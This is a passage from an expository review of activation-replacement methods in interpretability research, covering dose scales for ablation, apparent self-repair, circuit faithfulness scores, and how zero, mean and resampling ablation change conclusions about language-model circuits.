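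Partial redundancy also appeared in Greater-Than, the task about years. Replacing the output of one early MLP with its mean lowered performance by 0.374, replacing another's lowered it by 0.517, and replacing both lowered it by 1.107, about a quarter more than the sum of the separate drops. Each MLP still had a clear effect alone, so this is not overdetermination in the strict sense. The result fits Mueller's expectation that the effects of similar components mostly add together.

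### Every replacement as a dose

Moving a component gradually from one value to another also gives a way to compare replacement methods. Ahmad and colleagues start with a component that outputs a single number. Let a be its activation on the current prompt and a′ its activation on the matched prompt. The midpoint and the contrast are

m = (a + a′)/2 and Δ = a′ − a.

The component's actual value is then m − Δ/2, and the matched prompt's value is m + Δ/2. As long as Δ isn't zero, any replacement value v can be written as m − λΔ/2 for some number λ. Solving for λ gives

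λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

They call λ the dose. A dose of +1 leaves the component's value unchanged, −1 replaces it with the value from the matched prompt, and 0 sets it to the midpoint between the two, which favours neither prompt. A lower dose is a stronger intervention against the original signal, the reverse of what the word suggests.

In the toy model, a is 6 and a′ is 4 on the singular prompt, so m = 5, Δ = −2 and λ = v − 5. On the plural prompt the two values swap, so Δ = 2 and λ = 5 − v.

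| Value written in | Dose, singular | Score for "is" | Dose, plural | Score for "are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention (6 or 4) | +1 | 4 | +1 | 4 |
| A barely different value (5.9 or 4.1) | +0.9 | 3.7 | +0.9 | 3.7 |
| 5, the mean of the two | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The twin's value (4 or 6) | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| 0 | −5 | −14 | +5 | 16 |

Every score in the table lies on one line:

score for the correct verb = 1 + 3λ.

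The replacements measured the same response at different doses, although their results seemed to contradict each other. On the plural prompt, replacing the component's signal with zero makes it five times as strong as normal. Any constant gives the two prompts opposite doses, which is why every constant had the same average effect on the score.

In a real network, a method's dose varies from one pair of prompts to the next. Zero ablation gives a dose of 2m/Δ. Mean ablation gives a neutral dose on average if both kinds of prompt are equally common, but the dose can be far from neutral for a particular pair. Suppose a component's average is 5 but one pair has the values 6.2 and 5.8. The midpoint is 6 and the contrast is only −0.4, so replacing the component's value with 5 gives a dose of −5. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 in magnitude with mean ablation. Resampling from a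 balanced set gives a dose near +1 when the other prompt is of the same kind and near −1 when it is of the opposite kind.

### Repair, or the end of resistance?

The dose scale also suggests another explanation of self-repair. Suppose the contribution of 3(a − 5) in the toy model has two parts. The component contributes 4(a − 5) directly, and a later component reads the same signal and contributes −(a − 5). The score for the correct verb is then

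1 + 4λ − λ.

The later component always contributes −λ. In an ordinary run this is −1, which counts against the correct verb. If the experimenter writes in the mean, λ becomes 0. The direct contribution falls by 4, the later component's contribution rises from −1 to 0, and the total falls by only 3. The later component's contribution rises only because the signal it opposed is gone, but it looks as if the component has repaired a quarter of the damage. If the experimenter writes in the twin's value instead, the later component contributes +1 and appears to have switched to favoring the correct verb.

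Ahmad and colleagues propose that much apparent self-repair works this way. For a later component r, their law is

E(λ) = own + γλ

where E is the contribution of r to the correct answer, "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the dosed component, and the slope γ is fixed. They call r a counterweight if γ is negative and a relay if it is positive. The rival explanation is a switch. A true backup would stay unchanged while the first component's signal remained above some level, and would become active only below it. An ordinary ablation compares just two doses, so it can't tell a line from a switch. Intermediate doses can.

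To test the law, Ahmad and colleagues used four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The models judged whether factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. For each model, the researchers kept the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs. They then identified one or two neurons in each model that had a large effect on the verdict. Giving these neurons the values they took on the partner statement removed 53 to 57% of the total margin between right and wrong answers.

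They then used only the model's weights to select later neurons and directions that strongly promote or suppress words such as "true", "false" and "fake". To measure each one's contribution, they applied the same dose to both statements in a pair, copied the later component's value from the partner's run, and recorded how much of the margin disappeared. Copying reverses the component's signal instead of deleting it, so this measure would give −2λ in the toy example.

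Of the 81 directions the dosed neurons could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. One neuron in Gemma, summed over true and false statements, went from −2.1 in the ordinary run to about +1.1 when the two verdict neurons took their partner's values. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses of −1, 0 and +1 and used it to predict the results at −½ and +½. The lines explained 65 to 91% of the variation in these new measurements, depending on the model. They acknowledge that other smooth curves might have predicted the measurements too. The response levels off beyond −1, so they claim a straight line only between −1 and +1, and zeroing often falls outside that range.

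Directions whose input weights more closely matched what the verdict neurons write also tended to respond more strongly, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 between the match and the slope. This supports the idea that the connection exists before any ablation. But the same measure predicted a direction's ordinary contribution about equally well, and it doesn't distinguish counterweights from relays.

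On IOI in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' results are compatible with this. In their table, the effect of the head that favours the wrong name changes from −1.25 to +0.27 when the name movers are disabled, as a counterweight's would, though two measurements can't establish a line. Normalisation doesn't seem to be the main explanation in either of the other studies. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the change to it in the cases they checked, and Gong and colleagues identified the known backups even better, at 0.983, when they held normalisation fixed.

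A component with no effect in the intact model can still follow the line, even though it might seem to be a switch. If own is 0.3 and γ is −0.3, its contribution is zero at a dose of +1 and rises steadily as the dose falls. A single ablation in the intact model would miss it, as in Gong and colleagues' proof, so their method and the counterweight explanation can both be right about the same head.

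Apart from IOI, the evidence comes from only one task, in which the answer is read at a single token. Selecting components by vocabulary would miss any that compensate without promoting or suppressing words about truth, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold elsewhere in these models. Ahmad and colleagues also say that their results don't rule out real switches in other settings. The paper dates from October 2026 and has no known independent replication.

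### Does a graded series remove the need to choose?

Unlike a single replacement, a series of doses describes the whole pattern of response, as Lewis's theory of influence does, so no one value has to represent the component's absence. It can also show when a method that seems to remove a signal actually reverses or strengthens it.

But the experimenter has to choose a matched prompt before the scale is defined. Suppose someone pairs the singular prompt with another singular prompt on which the component outputs 5.9. The contrast is then −0.1, the slope falls from 3 to 0.15 per unit of dose, and an output of zero corresponds to a dose of −119. If the second prompt gives exactly the same value, as "The manger" should, the contrast is zero and the formula for λ divides by zero. Reporting the slope per unit of activation would avoid this problem, because that slope is 3 for any pair. But it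 doesn't show how large a change in activation is normal, and it doesn't allow a fair comparison between a component that varies by 2 and one that varies by 200.

When a component outputs more than one number, the matched prompt also determines the direction of the scale. In the earlier example of months in a circle around zero, January and July lie on opposite sides, so the line between them passes through zero and writing in zero is a neutral dose. The line from January to April doesn't pass through zero, so zero isn't a point on that scale. Ahmad and colleagues show that if later components respond linearly, each can still be assigned a dose, but the dose depends on which one receives the signal.

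Even a well-chosen pair of prompts tests only what differs between them, so a component that writes the same vector on every prompt has no dose to vary. When the component's output does differ, the midpoint comes closest to the excision standard and a dose of −1 comes closest to the change standard. The distance between these two doses is known, but the experimenter still has to decide whether the claim is about losing the signal or receiving the opposite one.

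## How far results depend on the replacement, and which rules have been proposed

That decision matters more when researchers test a whole circuit. To find out whether a circuit is enough for a task, they replace everything outside it, usually most of the network, and measure how much of the behaviour remains. In *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* (2024), Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders showed that this measure can vary greatly for the same circuit.

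### Retesting a well-known circuit

Their main example was the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) that Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 Small. The score is the share of the logit difference that survives:

recovered = logit difference with the rest replaced / logit difference of the intact model × 100%

Wang and colleagues reported a score of 87% for the circuit when they replaced the values of the heads outside it with their averages over prompts with three unrelated names. The circuit scored consistently lower when Miller and colleagues used values from individual prompts instead.

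Replacing connections instead of whole heads moved the score in the other direction. If an experimenter replaces only the heads outside a circuit, every connection between two heads inside it still works, including connections that the circuit doesn't list. Replacing every connection at each position where the circuit doesn't list it produced a median score well over 100%. The isolated circuit then gave the right name a wider lead than the whole model did. This test fits the original claim best, because Wang and colleagues specified their circuit by connections and positions.

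The score also rose with the number of prompts used to compute each average. Wang and colleagues had used about seven per sentence template. An average over so few prompts may still contain information about particular names and bias the model towards one of them.

The score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the intact model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 2 on both. Dividing the averages gives 80%. Dividing for each prompt gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. On the real circuit, the second method also gave substantially higher scores. Scores varied widely between prompts, and a few were in the tens of thousands of per cent. This can happen when the intact model barely prefers either name, because the divisor is then close to zero.

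The same researchers tested a circuit in Pythia 2.8B that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When they set the rest of the model to its mean values, the circuit could tell the sports apart. When they instead used values from prompts about other athletes, its score fell to zero. Guessing would have been right a third of the time, so the resampled values did more than remove information. They pushed the model towards a particular wrong sport strongly enough to override the circuit.

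When the researchers replaced the circuit and left the rest of the model alone, both kinds of replacement destroyed performance. The circuit's discoverers wanted to find where the model recalls the sport, not everything the answer requires. Their conclusion about location therefore still holds, although the circuit fails the resampling test of whether it is sufficient on its own.

### Disabling a component or disabling everything else

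Oskin measured the same contrast in 2026, in a model with GPT-2 Small's architecture. For each prediction, he replaced the components that his method had identified as responsible and counted how often the prediction changed. He then kept only those components and counted how often the prediction stayed the same.

| Replacement | Circuit replaced: prediction changes | Everything else replaced: prediction survives |
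|---|---|---|
| Zero | 81% | 33% |
| Mean | 74% | 5% |
| Value from another input | 75% | 3% |

The choice of replacement value changes the result by 7 percentage points in one test and by 30 in the other. Oskin traces the difference to contributions that cancel each other out. In this model, the contributions against the predicted token typically total twenty times the net contribution in its favour.

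Suppose a token's logit receives +210 from some components and −200 from others, and the circuit supplies the net 10. Any replacement that removes the circuit's signal lowers the logit by about 10. If the experimenter instead zeroes everything outside the circuit, the remaining +200 and −200 disappear together. But if values from another input replace them, the two sums may no longer match, and a 5% mismatch shifts the logit by 10, as much as the circuit's entire contribution.

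Zeroing thus makes a circuit look better than it is by removing the components that work against it. It can even produce a higher logit for the predicted token than the intact model does. In a separate test, Oskin zeroed every MLP unit and attention channel at the position of interest, and the answer stayed the same on 12% of predictions, so those answers can't be credited to any circuit.

These results don't show that small circuits are an artefact of zeroing, because Oskin also found them with another replacement. That search looked for small sets of components that preserve a prediction when everything else is replaced by the output of a fixed linear map applied to the state entering each layer. The typical set had 18 components, compared with 16 when the same search used zeros. The linear map is not a total ablation, since its output depends on the current input. Oskin excluded the quarter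 of predictions for which the map produced the right token without any circuit. The search also started afresh for each kind of replacement, so the similar sizes don't show that it found the same components. They support the claim that some small set is enough, but the score of any particular set may still depend heavily on what replaces the other components.

### Results that survived a second replacement

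The contrast between disabling a circuit and disabling its surroundings suggests that claims about what a model needs should be more stable than claims about what suffices. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tests this most broadly, covering six tasks, including addition, IOI and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

Li and Subramani built some circuits from attention heads and whole MLPs, and others from individual MLP neurons. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated the effect of patching each component from a matched prompt and kept the top 10% of components. They estimated these effects with two gradient-based methods, integrated gradients and relevance patching. A task's circuit consisted of the components kept for at least half of the examples.

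They then zeroed each circuit and measured accuracy on other examples. Necessity is the accuracy lost from zeroing the circuit minus the accuracy lost from zeroing a random set of the same size and makeup, divided by the intact model's accuracy. The specificity gap is how many more percentage points of accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is zeroed than when other tasks' circuits are. They repeated the tests using mean values from the matched prompts instead of zeros.

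| Circuit | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Gap, zero | Gap, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs, integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLPs, relevance patching | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, integrated gradients | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, relevance patching | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The main conclusion holds either way. Disabling another task's heads and MLPs harms a task almost as much as disabling its own, whereas neuron circuits are much more specific. Some individual results change more than the averages do. For neuron circuits in Llama 3.2 3B found with integrated gradients, the gap rises from 19.9 to 32.2 points. In the instruction-tuned version, the necessity of circuits found with relevance patching falls from 0.49 to 0.36.

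One reason for the stability is that both scores compare two sets of components that received the same kind of replacement, so damage that zeroing does to any set partly cancels out. Li and Subramani also compared only zero and mean replacement, which both belong to the excision standard, and did not test values from individual matched prompts.

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, report another case in which zeroing seems not to matter, but the evidence is weaker. They zeroed weights instead of activations, one matrix at a time, and checked the resulting text for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. In five models with about a billion parameters each, damaging attention produced a different mixture of symptoms from damaging MLPs.

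To see whether zeroing had caused the result, they repeated part of the experiment on Gemma 3 1B with three kinds of mean instead of zero. The agreement score in the table compares the direction of the attention–MLP difference with the direction found by zeroing, and a score of 1 means the two are the same. The damage correlation compares changes in next-token predictions.

| Replacement for the removed weights | Size relative to the removed weights | Agreement with zeroing | Damage correlation |
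|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the whole matrix | 0.2% | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Mean of each row | 2.5% | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| Mean of each column | 4.9% | 0.40 | 0.68 |

The mean of a whole matrix is so close to zero that the first row mostly compares zeroing with itself. Agreement drops by half with row and column means, although these means are still small. This check also measured general features of the text instead of the symptoms. Roll and colleagues conclude from it only that zeroing isn't uniquely responsible for the size of the disturbance.

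Using even the tiny whole-matrix mean instead of zero changed the generated text noticeably. On a standardised scale, texts differed from their zeroed counterparts by 1.37 on average, more than the difference of 1.16 between attention and MLP under zeroing. Changing one early token can alter everything a model writes after it. Averages over many texts can still be stable, but a claim about a single text would be unreliable.

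### When disabling one head gives two answers

Zeroing a component and replacing it with its mean can give different results even when only one component is replaced. In an informal experiment on Gemma 2 2B, the experimenter looked for the attention head that drives an autoencoder feature for repeated words and phrases. Zeroing one head reduced the feature's activity by 57%, far more than zeroing any other reported head. Replacing the same head with its mean raised the activity by 7%. The largest change from mean replacement was an increase of about 14%, from a different head.

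The experimenter concluded that zeroing had made a circuit appear that the model doesn't have, because the head's output is never exactly zero in normal operation. That may be right, but replacing the output with its mean can also mislead here, because every test sequence ended with a repeated token. If the head signals repetition and the mean was taken at that final position, the mean still carries the signal that the ablation was meant to remove. Rerunning the ablation with means from sequences without repetition would show whether this happened.

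The experimenter stressed that the work covered one model and one layer, took its exact effects from a single run, and did not include resampling. The qualitative result held in three separately trained autoencoders. Another feature in the same layer lost about 30% of its activity under both zero and mean replacement of a different head, so the two methods don't always give different results, even within this model.

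The distance between two replacement values partly explains how much their results differ. In the toy model of verb agreement, zero is five times as far from the mean as any real value is, and replacing with zero gives very different results from replacing with the mean. When a component's mean is close to zero, the two are nearly the same experiment. An experimenter can calculate this ratio of distances before running any ablation, but a small ratio doesn't guarantee similar results when the outcome is as unstable as a long generated text.

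How much the choice of replacement matters also depends on the outcome measured. A model's answer can stay the same while its margin over other answers shrinks, and a measure with a threshold may miss a difference that is visible in the activity of one feature. Results are most sensitive to the replacement when a test replaces most of a network and compares the result with a fixed target, such as 100% of a logit difference. A comparison between two circuits of equal size under the same replacement is more robust if the difference between them is large.

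### Does the replacement define the task?

Miller and colleagues argue that the best circuit for a set of prompts can be identified only after specifying how the rest of the network will be replaced. They write, "The ablation partly determines the task." They demonstrate this with Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer, so researchers know what every part does.

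One program computes, at each position in a text, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". An attention head needs the positions, which it receives through a connection from the input. Positions are the same for every text of a given length, so if the experimenter replaces the connection's value with one from another text of the same length, the output doesn't change. If the experimenter replaces it with zero, the program fails. The connection therefore counts as part of the circuit under zeroing but not under resampling.

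Arthur Conmy and colleagues had earlier used this program and one other to test three automatic methods for finding circuits. They determined the correct circuits by zeroing, but the methods searched by resampling, and all three seemed to miss connections. Miller and colleagues used resampling to determine the correct circuits as well, and adapted two of the methods to work on connections. All three methods then found the correct circuits perfectly.

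On this view, a researcher must decide whether working out positions is part of the task. For IOI, the researcher must decide whether the circuit should include whatever makes the model output a name at all. If so, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation. They recommend mean ablation if the researcher takes for granted that the model outputs a name and asks how it picks the right one. They also recommend replacing connections when a circuit is defined by connections, and keeping to the circuit's token positions when it specifies them. Beyond that, they see no generally correct choice.

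This explains disagreements over information that is constant across the prompts, but not every discrepancy. An average over seven prompts is a worse estimate of the same quantity than an average over a hundred, and the task is the same in both cases. Dividing before or after averaging also leaves the task unchanged and affects only how the results are summarised. If researchers attributed all such differences to the task, no low score could count as evidence against a circuit.

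### Zero as the rule for necessity

A more definite rule is to zero a component whenever the question is whether the model needs it. Zeroing is practical for benchmarks because it doesn't require a second prompt. A model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and no second prompt will match that text position by position.

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, used zeroing in this way. They identified attention heads that become active when further training teaches a model to reason step by step, then zeroed about 5 to 10 heads at a time in two DeepSeek models trained to imitate a larger reasoning model. For comparison, they also zeroed heads that were active only in the original model and heads involved in answering trivia questions. The table gives the percentage of problems from two mathematics competitions that the models solved.

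| Heads zeroed | 1.5B model: AIME 2024 | 1.5B model: AMC | 7B model: AIME 2024 | 7B model: AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 81.9 |
| Reasoning heads | 26.6 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 78.3 |
| Original model's heads | 30.0 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 83.1 |
| Trivia heads | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 79.5 |

Park and colleagues treat a change in performance as strong causal evidence that the zeroed heads are a critical part of the reasoning circuit, but the table doesn't support such a general reading. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the smaller model's drop from 30.0 to 26.6 is a difference of one problem. In the larger model, zeroing any of the three groups raised the AIME score.

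The trivia heads show the limits of zeroing more clearly. With these heads zeroed, the smaller model solved nothing, but it is hard to believe that they matter more for mathematics than the reasoning heads do. They may do something that every task requires, or zeroing them may have left later layers unable to work. Holding the heads at their mean would help separate these explanations. If the score recovered, the model would have depended on the heads' usual level of output rather than on what they encode about each problem.

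Park and colleagues also tried a gentler intervention on a mathematics model, halving the activations of one group of heads that emerge during reinforcement learning. Whether the model appeared to need these heads depended on the test. The AIME score fell from 13.3 to 3.3, but scores on two other mathematics tests rose, from 56 to 63 and from 38.5 to 42.1.

So the rule works for an engineer who plans to delete these heads, but it doesn't support every claim about necessity. In the toy model, zeroing the component raises the correct answer's score on plural prompts, even though the model uses the component to identify plural subjects.

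### Declaring the interventions and limiting the claim

A researcher could make a claim about how often the output changes by more than a stated amount across replacements drawn from a stated population, instead of defending one replacement value. If 300 randomly drawn replacements all leave the answer unchanged, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of that population would change it.

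Researchers still need to justify the population from which they draw replacement values. In the toy model, values drawn from the task's own prompts change the answer to a singular prompt half the time, while values drawn evenly between 5 and 6 never change it. Neither result alone describes the component. Declaring the population lets readers see the researcher's choice and object to it, but it can't reveal a dormant pathway that only an undeclared intervention would activate.

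Another safeguard is to claim no more than the type of evidence allows. The computer scientist Judea Pearl separates questions about association, intervention and counterfactuals. A probe that reads grammatical number from an activation establishes an association. An ablation tested on many prompts establishes the average effect of that intervention on the model's output for such prompts. Explaining why the model answered one particular prompt as it did is a counterfactual question, because it requires knowing how the model would have answered that prompt if something had been different.

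This distinction matters because average results are often overstated as claims about individual prompts. By Wang and colleagues' method, the IOI circuit recovers 87% of the logit difference on average, but results vary too widely between prompts to say that it explains 87% of each answer. Individual counterfactuals are much easier to test in networks than in medicine, because a network can run the same prompt again with one activation changed, while a patient can't receive both the drug and the placebo at the same moment. But the distinction doesn't determine which replacement activation to use. Writing in 0, 5 or 4 on a singular prompt is an intervention in each case, and each value supports a different claim about the component.

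### Reporting several replacements

Repeating a test with other replacement values often takes little compute, especially for a single head. Oskin's comparison shows why this is useful, because zeroing alone would have suggested that his circuits preserve a third of predictions. Li and Subramani's comparison makes their conclusion more credible, even though some individual numbers changed.

Agreement between replacements is informative only if they differ in a relevant way. In Roll and colleagues' check, the whole-matrix mean was unlikely to give a different result from zero. Agreement between zero, mean and random values, as in the tests of conditional co-ablation, is likewise little evidence of what would happen with values from a matched prompt. A useful set of replacements includes at least one that would expose the most likely error. If a component has a large constant output, the set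 should include both zero and the mean. If the claim is that the component encodes a particular distinction, the set should include a value from the other side of that distinction.

Averaging results that disagree would hide the reason they disagree. The sports circuit passed with mean replacement and failed with resampling because the rest of the model carried misleading information in only one of the tests. Running several tests and publishing only the best score can do more harm than running a single test, so it helps to choose the tests in advance and report every result.

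### Can a precise question choose for us?

One reply to all these proposals is that a clear enough question determines which replacement to use. Someone who wants to rebuild a behaviour from scratch should zero everything else, since the rebuilt version won't contain it. If the question is how a model tells the inputs in a given set apart, the replacement should come from that set. The set is also part of the question, since it determines which information the replacement keeps.

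Miller and colleagues' position is compatible with this reply, which treats the replacement as part of the specification of the task. But the question has to be more precise than it first appears. Suppose someone asks how a model would perform without what a component encodes about the current prompt, and agrees to use the task's own prompts. Let f(x, A) be the model's performance on prompt x with replacement A. Mean ablation measures

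f(x, average of A)

and resampling, repeated many times, measures

average of f(x, A).

Replacing A with its mean and replacing it with resampled values give the same average result if performance responds linearly to A. In the toy model, the score for the correct verb responds linearly, and both methods give an average of 1. The share of correct answers does not. The model gets every prompt right with the mean but only half of them with resampled values, because it fails whenever the value comes from the other kind of prompt. The question must therefore also specify the measure of performance, and whether the component should carry no signal or a possibly false one.

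Published claims are often imprecise about the tests behind them. Miller and colleagues describe each test by six choices: the size of the units, whether to replace components or connections, the replacement value, the token positions, whether to destroy or restore the signal, and whether to act on the circuit or on its surroundings. A claim such as "these heads perform the reasoning" specifies almost none of these choices. No two of the seven earlier studies they reviewed made the same six. In the Tracr experiments, the researchers had fully specified both the answer key and the search methods, but the key and the methods used different replacements, and the mismatch looked like a failure of the methods.
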